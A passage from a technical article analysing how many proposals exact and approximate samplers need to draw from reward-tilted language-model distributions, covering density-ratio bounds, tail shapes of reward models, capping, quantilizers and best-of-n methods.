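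Applying the identity to the rewards gives the same answer. The special response's reward is 13.8 temperatures above the others, and 99.9% of the target's outputs fall short by that amount. So the average shortfall is also about 13.8 temperatures, and its exponential is about 986,000.

Changing the weight while keeping the base probability at 10^−9 shows where exp(KL) catches up:

| Weight of the special response | Share of outputs | M | exp(KL) |
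|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 1.000006 |
| 10^6 | 0.1% | 999,000 | 1.013 |
| 10^9 | 50% | 5.0 × 10^8 | 15,800 |
| 10^12 | 99.9% | 9.99 × 10^8 | 9.72 × 10^8 |

M stays close to the weight until it approaches the limit of 10^9 set by the base probability. exp(KL) barely changes until the special response makes up a noticeable share of the outputs. Even when that share is one half, exp(KL) underestimates M by a factor of more than 30,000.

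The special response can be a bad one. If a reward model wrongly gives one odd string a very high score, that string sets r_max and slows the sampler on every run, including runs that never draw it. Sampling from the base model would rarely reveal this error, since a million draws would miss the string 99.9% of the time.

### Rewards that add up over tokens

A large gap also arises without an outlier response, when many small preferences add up over a long text. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) studies such rewards under the simplifying assumptions that the model draws its tokens independently and that the reward of a response is the sum of the rewards of its tokens. Under these assumptions, log M and the KL divergence are also sums over tokens, so both M and exp(KL) grow exponentially with length.

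Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use an example in which every token is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the tilt multiplies the probability of a response by e for each 1 it contains. In the notation used here, the reward is the number of ones and λ = 1. For a single token,

Z = (1 + e)/2 = 1.859

M = e/1.859 = 1.462

KL = 0.731 − 0.620 = 0.111.

A tilted token is 1 with probability 0.731, and log Z is 0.620. For 100 tokens, M is 1.462^100, or about 3 × 10^16, and exp(KL) is exp(11.09), or about 66,000. At a million proposals per second, an exact sampler would take about a thousand years to produce one response.

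The string of 100 ones has the largest density ratio and the top reward of 100, but its probability under the target is only 2.5 × 10^−14. A typical tilted response has 73 ones, so its reward is 27 temperatures below the maximum. Roughly one base-model response in 430,000 has at least 73 ones, so ordinary sampling can find responses that good. But the exact sampler accepts a response with 73 ones only with probability exp(−27), about two in a trillion, because it must produce such responses and the string of 100 ones in the right proportion.

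The result depends on whether the reward is a sum or an average. Suppose the reward is instead the share of tokens equal to 1, so that it always lies between 0 and 1, and the temperature stays at 0.1:

| Tokens | M, sum at β = 1 | exp(KL), sum at β = 1 | M, average at β = 0.1 | exp(KL), average at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.7 | 3.03 | 44.7 | 3.03 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^16 | 65,800 | 131 | 1.13 |
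| 1,000 | 9.6 × 10^164 | 1.5 × 10^48 | 147 | 1.01 |

With an averaged reward, M levels off at exp(5) = 148 as responses get longer, while exp(KL) falls back to 1. The share of ones in a long response is almost always close to one half, so rewards vary less with length, and at a fixed temperature the tilted distribution approaches the base model. The exact sampler still needs about 148 proposals, because nearly every proposal's reward is about 0.5 below the maximum, or five times the temperature.

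#### Sampling token by token

Rejection sampling needs an enormous number of draws in the summed case because it accepts or rejects only complete responses. Rohatgi and colleagues compare the largest density ratio for a whole response with the largest ratio for any single token given the tokens before it. The first can reach 2^H for a response of H tokens even if the second never exceeds 2. In the example with 100 tokens, a sampler could accept or reject each token separately, keeping every 1 and keeping a 0 with probability 1/e. It would draw 146 tokens on average and produce exactly the tilted distribution.

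This shortcut works because the reward of later tokens does not depend on earlier ones. In general, the sampler needs the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions of each partial response. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing this value is typically intractable and that approximations can fail badly. If the estimate in the binary example lags one token behind, it assigns the same value to both candidates for the next token, and the sampler reproduces the untilted base model.

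#### Tokens that depend on one another

In real language models, tokens depend on earlier tokens, and this dependence can greatly shrink the gap. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* treats models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. For long responses, Z grows per token by a factor equal to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix whose entries are the transition probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β).

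In a correlated version of the binary example, the first token is still a fair coin flip, but each later token repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. Half of all tokens are still ones on average, and the reward is still the number of ones with λ = 1. The eigenvalue rises from 1.859 for independent tokens to 2.464. For 100 tokens, M falls from 3 × 10^16 to about 30,000, and exp(KL) falls from 66,000 to about 8,600.

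The base model now writes 100 ones in a row about once in 68,000 responses. The tilted distribution gives that string a probability of 44%, and its responses contain 98.7 ones on average. The average reward is below the maximum by 1.25 times the temperature, so M is 3.5 times exp(KL), compared with almost 500 billion times when the tokens are independent.

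## Calculations for unbounded rewards: finite KL with infinite expected cost

If the reward has no upper limit, the base model exceeds every reward level with positive probability. The density ratio exp(r/β)/Z then exceeds every number with positive probability, so M is infinite at every temperature, even if the tilt is so weak that the KL divergence is almost zero. The divergences of finite order depend on how fast the upper tail of the reward distribution falls.

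### Normal, exponential and heavier tails

Suppose the rewards of base-model responses follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then Z = exp(λ²/2), where λ = 1/β is the tilt strength, and the rewards of tilted responses are normal with mean λ and variance 1. The divergences are

KL = λ × λ − λ²/2 = λ²/2

D_α = αλ²/2.

D_α is finite at every finite order α, but it grows in proportion to α without limit. At λ = 0.1, exp(KL) is 1.005 but M is infinite. At λ = 2, exp(D_α) is 7.39 at order 1, 54.6 at order 2 and about 490 million at order 10.

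An exponential reward with mean 1 exceeds x with probability exp(−x). The factor exp(λr) grows faster than this probability shrinks unless λ is below 1, so Z is finite only for λ < 1. In that range Z = 1/(1 − λ), the tilted reward is exponential with mean 1/(1 − λ), and

KL = λ/(1 − λ) + log(1 − λ).

The divergence of order α is finite only if αλ < 1. At λ = 0.5, KL is 0.307 and exp(KL) is 1.36, but the order-2 divergence is infinite.

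For still heavier tails, there is no tilted distribution to sample because Z is infinite at every temperature. This happens whenever the reward is heavy-tailed as defined in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), meaning that exp(tx) times the probability of exceeding x tends to infinity for every positive t. Power laws and lognormal distributions meet this definition.

| Base-model reward | Tilted distribution exists | KL | Finite Rényi orders | M |
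|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded above | for every λ | finite | all, including ∞ | finite |
| Standard normal | for every λ | λ²/2 | all finite orders | infinite |
| Exponential, mean 1 | for λ < 1 | λ/(1 − λ) + log(1 − λ) | below 1/λ | infinite |
| Heavy-tailed | never | undefined | none | undefined |

Transforming a reward can move it from one row to another without changing how it ranks responses. Zhang and colleagues make rewards heavier-tailed by raising their absolute value to a power and keeping the sign. If a standard normal reward is squared in this way, the tilted distribution exists only for λ below 1/2, and if it is cubed, the distribution exists for no positive λ.

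M can be infinite even when the reward is discrete. For example, tilting a Poisson distribution with rate 10 gives a Poisson distribution with rate 11 when the reward is the count k and λ = log 1.1. The KL divergence is only 11 log 1.1 − 1 ≈ 0.048, but the density ratio, exp(−1) × 1.1^k, has no upper limit. Only about one target draw in 150 million has a ratio above 10. Researchers have used this pair to test an approximate sampler, since ignoring such rare counts barely changes the output.

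### What an infinite M rules out

Von Neumann's procedure needs an acceptance bound of at least M. *Regenerative Rejection Sampling* (2026) lists a known, finite bound among the method's assumptions. No finite bound exists when the reward is unbounded.

If M is infinite, every exact sampler covered by the lower bound, however elaborate, needs infinitely many proposals on average.

A sampler can be certain to stop even if its mean number of proposals is infinite. In *Adaptive Greedy Rejection Sampling*, Flamich and Theis (2023) extend greedy rejection sampling from discrete distributions to general ones. They prove that it stops with probability one and samples exactly from the target distribution whenever the KL divergence is finite. With an unbounded reward, its mean number of proposals is infinite, but the mean logarithm of that number is at most KL + 1.69.

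For a standard normal reward at λ = 1, where KL is 0.5, the greedy sampler accepts its first proposal in 62% of runs and finishes within about 320 proposals in 99% of runs. Capping runs at that length would give an average of about 10 proposals. The average grows without limit as the cap is raised, because the remaining runs are rare but extremely long.

*Greedy Poisson Rejection Sampling* (2023) proves that a second exact sampler stops with probability one. The proof uses the fact that the average excess of the density ratio w over a level h falls to zero as h approaches the largest ratio. If w is unbounded, the same holds as h grows to infinity, because w has a finite average of 1 under the base model. Like the original greedy method, this sampler needs Z, so it is impractical for language models.

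The infinite mean also depends on the proposals. For the normal reward at λ = 2, if a different model's rewards were normal with mean 0 and variance 5.83, and both models had the same distribution of responses at each reward level, M would be finite because the wider distribution has more probability in the upper tail than the target does. Its value would be 3.65, below even the exp(KL) of 7.39 for the base model. Flamich and Theis use wider proposals to fix a related problem. In their example, M is finite for every individual target but infinite on average over targets, because hard targets are not rare enough. Similarly, a language model's M could be finite for every prompt but infinite on average over prompts.

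### Responses of limited length

Real language models have a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length, so they have finitely many possible responses and the reward is bounded. One could therefore object that these calculations don't apply to them. Kwa and colleagues grant this point in a footnote. They treat a reward as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

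If there is a largest reward, M is finite and at most 1/p, where p is the total base probability of the responses with that reward. But this bound can be very large. For example, if only one response has the largest reward, and its 1,000 tokens have an average log probability of −1, then p is exp(−1000), or about 10^−434, and the bound is about 10^434.

Suppose that rewards follow the standard normal curve out to a single best response with this probability. The largest reward is then about 44.6. At λ = 2, the KL divergence is still 2, but an exact sampler needs a mean of M ≈ 10^38 proposals, which makes it as unusable as if the mean were infinite.

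### Capping the reward

Developers can also impose an upper limit by replacing every reward above a cap c with c. The reward then has a maximum, and von Neumann's procedure samples exactly from the tilted distribution of the capped reward. For a standard normal reward at λ = 2, the normaliser becomes

Z = exp(2) Φ(c − 2) + exp(2c) (1 − Φ(c)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The first term comes from responses below the cap and the second from those above it.

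| Cap | M | exp(KL) | Total variation distance from the uncapped target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 | 3.35 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 407 | 7.05 | 0.0098 |
| 6 | 22,000 | 7.39 | 0.00001 |
| none | infinite | 7.39 | 0 |

Raising the cap from 4 to 6 multiplies M by 54 but changes the probability of any event by less than one percentage point. The KL divergence stays near 2 because only 2.3% of target responses have rewards above 4 without a cap, and 1.3% do with a cap of 4. A cap of 2 requires far fewer proposals but affects half of the original target's responses, so the output differs substantially.

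Whether capping the rewards matters depends on what the high rewards represent. In Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. If the highest scores are instead errors of the reward model, a cap removes little of value. Kwa and colleagues also note that researchers training agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

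### High reward at almost no KL divergence

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the tilted distribution does not exist, but a model can still be trained on the objective the tilt comes from, which is average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this objective has no maximum, because for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

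The construction raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c, and leaves the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold unchanged. As t grows, the divergence goes to zero, but the average reward still rises by roughly c or more.

For example, let the base model's reward exceed x with probability x^−2 for every x above 1, so that its average is 2. Rewards above a million have a base probability of 10^−12 and an average of two million. A model that produces them once in a thousand responses has an average reward of about 2,002 and a KL divergence of 0.020. Raising the threshold to a billion and lowering the frequency to one in a million keeps the average reward at about 2,002 and reduces the divergence to 0.00003. The maximum density ratios of the two models to the base model are 10^9 and 10^12.

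Such a model may be no better than the base model. Kwa and colleagues split the reward into true utility plus an error. If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed but utility is light-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from the base model gains almost no utility, however high its reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

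The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow without limit, in which case utility could rise too. They also prove that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal model's average utility grows without limit as the temperature falls. However, they say that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

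*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) finds a similar division for best-of-N in a bounded model of reward errors. As N grows, the quality of the selected response keeps improving if the errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace (which have exponential tails), and falls back to the base model's average if they are heavy-tailed.

### Measured tails of reward models

Most measurements have found light tails. Kwa and colleagues studied two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling, and the rewards looked approximately normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's rewards also looked normal, but an outlier made Starling's ambiguous. The chat responses are the more relevant test, since no developer would use random tokens as proposals.

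Drawing n samples can't reliably find responses much rarer than one in n, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 2.24 on Starling, while Llama's responses averaged 0.33. Its log probability under Llama was about −1,340, or a probability of about 10^−582. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise responded like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain only 0.019 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed case, a small KL divergence can instead allow a large gain.

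If 2.24 were the largest reward, the finite-set bound of 1/p would allow M to be as high as 10^582. But Jensen's bound, which uses only the gap between the largest and the average reward, would limit M to 188 million at β = 0.1 and to 45 at β = 0.5. The true maximum reward may be higher, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model, to score 5,000 completions for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The main body of the scores was irregular, but a normal curve fitted the upper tail closely. If the tail stayed normal at arbitrarily high scores, the tilted distribution would exist at every temperature and M would be infinite. The data cannot show whether it does, because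 5,000 draws give little information about responses rarer than one in several thousand.

A light tail does not make the highest-scoring responses good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, applied six reward models to 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a larger variance. If both groups have normal scores, tilting multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by

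exp(−λ(μ_c − μ_w) + λ²(σ_w² − σ_c²)/2),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose correct answers lead by 1 on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct and 1.5 for wrong answers. At λ = 0.8 the odds of a wrong answer fall by a third. At λ = 1.6 they are back at the base model's level, and at λ = 3 they are 14 times as high. A stronger tilt would then cost more proposals and give worse answers.

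How often this happens varies. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) plots the scores that four reward models gave to responses to one school mathematics problem. Under the best of the four, the highest-scoring response was correct. The paper does not fit a tail to these scores. Gui and colleagues tested several domains and found that failures caused by the upper tail were rare and occurred only in code generation.

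Estimates of tail shape can also mislead. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined a toxicity classifier whose scores are probabilities. A standard fit at the 95th percentile indicated very heavy tails for all four language models tested, although scores bounded between 0 and 1 cannot have them. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log odds and refitted at the 99th percentile, the estimated tails were light. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009.

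For a bounded reward, it is most useful to know how often responses score close to the cap. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates this for rewards between 0 and 1, assuming that the probability of scoring within u of the cap is about u^(1/κ) for small u. If that holds all the way to the cap, M grows like β^(−1/κ) at low temperatures. The estimate uses only the highest-scoring responses in a sample, and is noisy if it uses too few of them, while using too many includes responses that do not follow the power law.

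### Limits on the density ratio

Another approach is to choose a target whose density ratio w never exceeds a constant C. No event is then more than C times as likely as under the base model, and exact sampling needs at most C proposals on average. In the power-law example, a limit of 100 excludes both models with an average reward of 2,002 and allows an average reward of at most 20.

A quantilizer, a design from the AI safety literature, has such a limit. It samples at random from the best fraction q of the base model's outputs, so its density ratio is 1/q for those outputs and zero for the rest. For the standard normal reward, a quantilizer with q = 5.8% has an average reward of 2, the same as the tilted distribution at λ = 2. Rejection sampling takes 17 proposals on average for the quantilizer, compared with infinitely many for the tilted distribution. The quantilizer's KL divergence is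 higher, 2.85 instead of 2, because the exponential tilt has the lowest possible KL divergence for a given average reward.

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average squared density ratio. The optimal density ratio then rises linearly with the reward:

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − t)/β),

with t chosen so that w averages 1 over base-model responses. For rewards between 0 and R_max, w is at most 1 + R_max/β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1 that is 11, while the exponential tilt can reach almost exp(10) = 22,026. (Huang and colleagues give exp(R_max/β) as a lower bound for the exponential tilt. It is an upper bound, since Z is at least 1 when rewards are never negative.)

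The linear form does not help if the reward is unbounded, because w is unbounded too. Zhang and colleagues derive the optimum under a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order α above 1. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow a distribution over only top-reward responses, w is proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α − 1)) above a threshold t and zero below it. Order 2 gives the linear form. As the order rises, the exponent falls towards zero and w approaches a constant above the threshold, as in a quantilizer. When w is constant there, the density ratio has a finite maximum for any reward distribution, including heavy-tailed ones.

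## Proofs about approximate sampling: where exp(KL) does apply

An exact sampler needs M proposals on average because it must return the responses with the largest density ratios in exactly the right proportion. A sampler that is allowed a small error can return those responses less often than it should and stop much sooner.

Total variation distance is a natural measure of this error for a single output. If someone sees one output and has to guess whether it came from an exact sampler or an approximate one with error ε, the best possible guess is right with probability 1/2 + ε/2, as Flamich and Wells point out. For an error of 0.01, that is 50.5%. Errors add up over many outputs. One can pair each approximate output with an exact one so that the two differ with probability ε, so an error of 0.01 means about one changed output in a hundred.

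### Clipped rejection sampling

Clipped rejection sampling uses an acceptance bound T below M and accepts a response y with probability min(w(y)/T, 1). This is von Neumann's procedure with r_max set too low, which has the same effect as capping the reward at β log(TZ).

The acceptance rate and the error both depend on the E-divergence, which measures how much of the target lies above the bound:

ℰ(T) = E_ref[max(w − T, 0)].

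Equivalently, ℰ(T) is the target probability that w exceeds T, minus T times the base probability that w exceeds T. It is therefore at most the target probability that w exceeds T.

Since min(w, T) equals w − max(w − T, 0), and w averages 1 over base-model responses, the acceptance rate is

E_ref[min(w, T)]/T = (1 − ℰ(T))/T.

The average number of proposals is the inverse of this, T* = T/(1 − ℰ(T)), which is slightly more than T. The accepted responses have density ratio min(w, T)/(1 − ℰ(T)), with a maximum of T*. They are rarer than under the target only where w exceeds T*, and adding up the missing probability there gives the total variation error:

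error = E_ref[max(w − T*, 0)] = ℰ(T*).

In the three-response example, setting T to B's ratio of 2.23 makes the sampler always accept B and C. The average number of proposals falls from 6.06 to 2.32. C's share of the output falls from 6.1% to 2.3%, and the combined share of A and B rises by the same amount, so the error is 0.037.

A developer may also want a fixed limit of N proposals. The sampler rejects all N with probability at most exp(−N/T*), and the same bound holds for an exact sampler with M in place of T*. If all N are rejected, Huang and colleagues' sampler returns one more base-model response without testing it. The total error is at most ℰ(T*) + exp(−N/T*).

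### Why no other sampler does better

Flamich and Wells prove that no sampler with the same average number of proposals has a smaller error than the clipped sampler, even if it can go back to earlier proposals. Most of the argument is in the proof of the lower bound for exact samplers, which showed that a sampler outputs a member of any set S with probability at most E[K] π_ref(S), where E[K] is its average number of proposals. This step doesn't require the sampler to be exact, so the density ratio of an approximate sampler's output is also at most E[K]. Wherever w is larger than E[K], that ratio is below w by at least w − E[K]. The total shortfall is therefore at least ℰ(E[K]), which is the clipped sampler's error.

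Block and Polyanskiy had proved the corresponding result for a fixed number of proposals, n. Any rule that picks one of n base-model responses has an error of at least ℰ(n), however it uses their rewards.

The function ℰ therefore gives the best possible trade-off between error and the average number of proposals, T. At T = 1, it equals the distance between the base model and the target, which is the error from accepting a single draw without testing it. It falls to zero at T = M. If M is infinite but the tilted distribution exists, ℰ(T) still tends to zero as T grows, so any positive error is achievable with a finite average number of proposals.

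### Two cases with very different trade-offs

For a standard normal reward at λ = 2, log w is 2r − 2. It is normally distributed over tilted responses, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. M is infinite, and exp(KL) is 7.4.

With a bound of T = 775, 1% of the target lies above the bound, and the clipped sampler needs 778 proposals on average. Its error is only 0.0041, because it still returns responses above the bound, though less often than it should. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, the average falls to 403 proposals. With a limit of 3,600 proposals at T = 775, about 1% of runs reach the limit and the total error is at most 0.014.

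exp(KL) proposals are far too few here. With an average of 7.4 proposals, no sampler can have an error below 0.33. A single base-model draw has an error of 0.68.

In the rare-response example, by contrast, M is 999,000, but a single base-model draw is already within 0.001 of the target. Reducing the error further takes almost as many proposals as exact sampling. Each extra proposal lowers the error by only 10^−9, the base probability of the special response, so halving the error to 0.0005 takes 499,000 proposals on average.

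An approximate sampler with a total variation error of 0.001 may never return the special response, and the error is the same whether that response is valuable or a mistake of the reward model.

Long texts fall in between. For the 100 independent binary tokens at λ = 1, M was about 3 × 10^16. Allowing an error of 0.01 reduces this by a factor of 50 million, to 620 million, which is still more than 9,000 times exp(KL).

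### How many proposals suffice if only a divergence is known

Computing ℰ requires the whole distribution of w, but often only a bound on some divergence is available. Block and Polyanskiy asked how many proposals are enough for every pair of distributions that satisfies such a bound. For the KL divergence, the answer is about exp(KL/ε).

A short proof of the upper bound, in a form due to Flamich and Wells, uses the function f(w) = w log w − w + 1. Its average over base-model responses is the KL divergence. It is never negative, and it is convex, so it lies above its tangent line at any T > 1. The tangent has slope log T, which gives

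f(w) ≥ log T × max(w − T, 0).

Averaging both sides gives KL ≥ log T × ℰ(T), or ℰ(T) ≤ KL/log T. So the error is at most ε once the average number of proposals reaches exp(KL/ε).

Block and Polyanskiy's own sampler discards every response with a ratio above its threshold instead of capping the ratio. They bound the number of responses it requires by exp(4 KL/ε) times a factor that grows like log(1/ε). The 4 in the exponent makes a large difference. For a KL divergence of 2 and an error ε of 0.1, exp(KL/ε) is 485 million and exp(4 KL/ε) is about 5.5 × 10^34. Flamich and Wells also show that exp((KL + 1.06)/ε) proposals are enough for A* coding if it stops there and returns the best candidate so far. This version needs neither a threshold nor Z, but choosing the number of proposals still requires the KL divergence.

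In the worst case, the number of proposals must grow exponentially in 1/ε. Block and Polyanskiy construct pairs of base model and target for which any rule with error ε needs at least ½ exp(KL/(2ε)) proposals, where KL is the allowed divergence. In their construction, the base model produces a certain set of responses with probability ε/n, and the target produces them with probability 2ε. The chance that n proposals include any of these responses is at most ε, so no rule can bring the error below ε.

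For ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000,000, the base model gives such a response once in 20 million draws and the target once in ten. The KL divergence is 1.36 and exp(KL) is 3.9, but reaching an error of 0.05 takes a million proposals. The guarantee exp(KL/ε) is about 600 billion. Both distributions can come from a language model with a two-valued reward, so the worst case remains even if we consider only tilted distributions.

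In this construction, the pair of distributions changes with n. Block and Polyanskiy also give, for any ζ > 0, a fixed pair with finite KL divergence for which the error falls no faster than a constant times (1/log n)^(1+ζ). When ζ is close to zero, halving the error requires roughly squaring the number of proposals.

A bound on a higher Rényi divergence gives a much milder dependence on ε. For order α above 1, Block and Polyanskiy's guarantee is, up to logarithmic factors,

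exp(D_α) × ε^(−1/(α − 1)).

At order α = 2, halving the error ε doubles the guaranteed number of proposals. At order 3, it multiplies the number by 1.4. As α tends to infinity, the dependence on ε disappears and exp(D_α) tends to M.

The next table again uses the normal reward at λ = 2. Its order-2 column lists 1 + (exp(D_2) − 1)/(2ε), which follows from the tangent argument with f(w) = (w − 1)².

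| Error ε | Fewest proposals on average | Guarantee from D_2 | Guarantee from KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 269 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 0.01 | 403 | 2,681 | 7.2 × 10^86 |
| 0.001 | 1,960 | 26,800 | 3.9 × 10^868 |

The KL guarantee is useless here because it must hold even for targets that put a small share of their probability on responses with enormous density ratios. A normal reward has few such responses, and D_2 reflects this. But D_2 can also be too pessimistic. For an exponential reward with mean 1 at λ = 0.5, D_2 is infinite, yet ℰ(T) is exactly 1/(4T) for T ≥ 1, so an error of 0.01 takes only 25 proposals on average.

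### Estimating an average

exp(KL) without the division by ε appears in a different problem. Suppose a developer wants the average of some quantity g over tilted responses, such as the share that contain an error, and doesn't need the responses themselves. Importance sampling draws n responses from the base model and averages g(y) w(y) over them. If Z is unknown, one can weight each response by exp(r/β) and divide by the sum of the weights.

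Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for this if log w is concentrated around its mean under the target. With n = exp(KL + t) samples, for t ≥ 0, the average absolute error is at most

‖g‖ × (exp(−t/4) + 2 √P(log w > KL + t/2)),

where ‖g‖ is the root mean square of g over tilted responses and P is the probability under the target. The bound is small once t is several times larger than the spread of log w.

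For the other direction, they take g to be 1 for every response, so that the correct average is 1. The estimate is then the estimated normaliser divided by the true one. With exp(KL − t) samples, it reaches 1 − δ with probability at most

exp(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

With too few samples, the estimate of Z is usually too low because the base model has not yet produced the high-reward responses that make up most of the average.

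The binary tokens are a case of one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, which compares two binomial distributions. For H tokens, log w has mean 0.111 H (the KL divergence) and standard deviation 0.443 √H under the target. For 10,000 tokens these are 1,109 and 44 nats, so log w varies little relative to its mean. But exp(KL) is accurate only on a logarithmic scale, because a difference of 44 nats is a factor of about 10^19.

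The usual way to choose a sample size is to compute the variance of the estimate, which depends on exp(D_2). For 100 tokens this gives about 255 million samples, while exp(KL) is 65,800. But at that length log w has a mean of 11.1 nats and a standard deviation of 4.4, so 65,800 samples are too few for a reliable estimate.

The condition on log w fails for the normal reward at λ = 2, where the standard deviation of log w equals its mean. At λ = 10, log w has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, so the theorem becomes informative. For this λ, the variance calculation would suggest exp(100) samples, the square of exp(KL).

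Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show that over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate's relative error tends to zero if and only if w(y)/n tends to zero in probability for responses y drawn from the target. This means n must be much larger than the density ratio of nearly every target response. Chatterjee and Diaconis had left open what happens when log n is within about one spread of the KL divergence. Beh and colleagues show that if the fluctuations of log w are unbounded above after rescaling, as they are for the binary tokens, then exp(KL + c × spread) samples are not enough for any fixed c.

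The new condition also shows that exp(KL) can greatly overstate the number of draws needed. Suppose a target gives 1% of its probability to a response with log w = 1,000 and otherwise matches the base model. That response raises the mean of log w under the target, which is the KL divergence, to about 10, so exp(KL) is about 22,000. But because the other 99% of the target matches the base model, the distribution of a single base-model draw is within 0.01 of the target in total variation, and a modest number of draws estimates the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 to within a few hundredths.

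Estimating the probability of a rare event takes more samples if the error must be small relative to that probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is then the divergence of the target conditioned on the event. In the rare-response example, estimating how often the target returns the special response takes on the order of 10^9 samples, although one sample estimates Z to within 0.1%.

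None of these theorems guarantees an exact draw. Importance sampling produces a weighted collection of base-model responses, and the weighted average over that collection can be accurate even when M is infinite.

### Drawing one response from the weighted collection

Soft best-of-n turns the collection into a single output by choosing one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β). It needs only the rewards and the temperature, and it always uses n proposals.

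*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its output distribution π_n approaches the tilted distribution at a rate of 1/n in KL divergence. The proof starts from the probability that the sampler selects y when the other n − 1 responses are random. Replacing the sum of their weights by its average can only lower this probability, by Jensen's inequality, so

π_β(y)/π_n(y) ≤ 1 + (w(y) − 1)/n.

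Taking logarithms, averaging over tilted responses and applying Jensen's inequality again gives

KL(π_β ‖ π_n) ≤ log(1 + (exp(D_2) − 1)/n).

For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is also at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n for any base model. At β = 0.1, this is about 5,500/n.

The paper also argues, incorrectly, that the total variation error can't fall faster than 1/√n. Summing the first inequality over the responses with w above 1 shows that the error is at most exp(D_2)/n. For the normal reward at λ = 2, about 5,500 proposals therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

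The bounds depend on exp(D_2), the density ratio averaged over tilted responses. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity coverage. If D_2 is infinite, the bounds give no information, though the method may still work.

Soft best-of-n is simpler than clipping but uses its proposals less efficiently. In the three-response example, soft best-of-3 has an error of 0.092, while the clipped sampler has an error of 0.037 and uses 2.32 proposals on average. This comparison favors the clipped sampler because its threshold is well chosen, and a developer would have to find such a threshold without knowing Z.

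### Exact draws, approximate draws and averages

An exact draw takes M proposals on average. For a draw within ε of the target, the lowest possible average number of proposals is the value of T at which ℰ(T) falls to ε. Estimating an average over target responses requires n to be well above the density ratios of nearly all of those responses. The 99th percentile of w over tilted responses roughly indicates how large those ratios are.

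| Target | M | Proposals for error 0.01 | 99th percentile of w | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail filter, 1% pass | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Rare response | 999,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.01 |
| Normal reward, λ = 2 | infinite | 403 | 775 | 7.4 |
| Exponential reward, λ = 0.5 | infinite | 25 | 50 | 1.36 |
| 100 binary tokens, λ = 1 | 3.1 × 10^16 | 6.2 × 10^8 | 1.3 × 10^9 | 65,800 |

Approximate draws and averages both depend on how large w is for most target responses, so the third and fourth columns are close in every row. exp(KL) describes that size well only if log w varies little over the target. It matches for the pass/fail filter, where log w is constant. For the binary tokens, the logarithms of the last two columns are 21 and 11, and the ratio of these logarithms approaches 1 as the text gets longer. M depends on the largest value of w, so it can be infinite even when a few dozen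 proposals are enough for an error of 0.01.

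## Algorithms for an unknown largest reward

Von Neumann's procedure is exact only if its acceptance bound is at least M, and clipped rejection sampling works well only with a carefully chosen bound. Setting either bound for a language model requires knowing the largest reward for the prompt, which cannot be determined with certainty from a sample of responses.

Suppose that the rewards of base-model responses to some prompt are uniform between 0 and 0.7, and the temperature is 0.05. M is then 14. If a single response with probability one in a million had reward 1 instead, M would rise to about 5,600, and that response would make up about 0.6% of samples from the target. Ten thousand draws from the base model would miss it 99% of the time.

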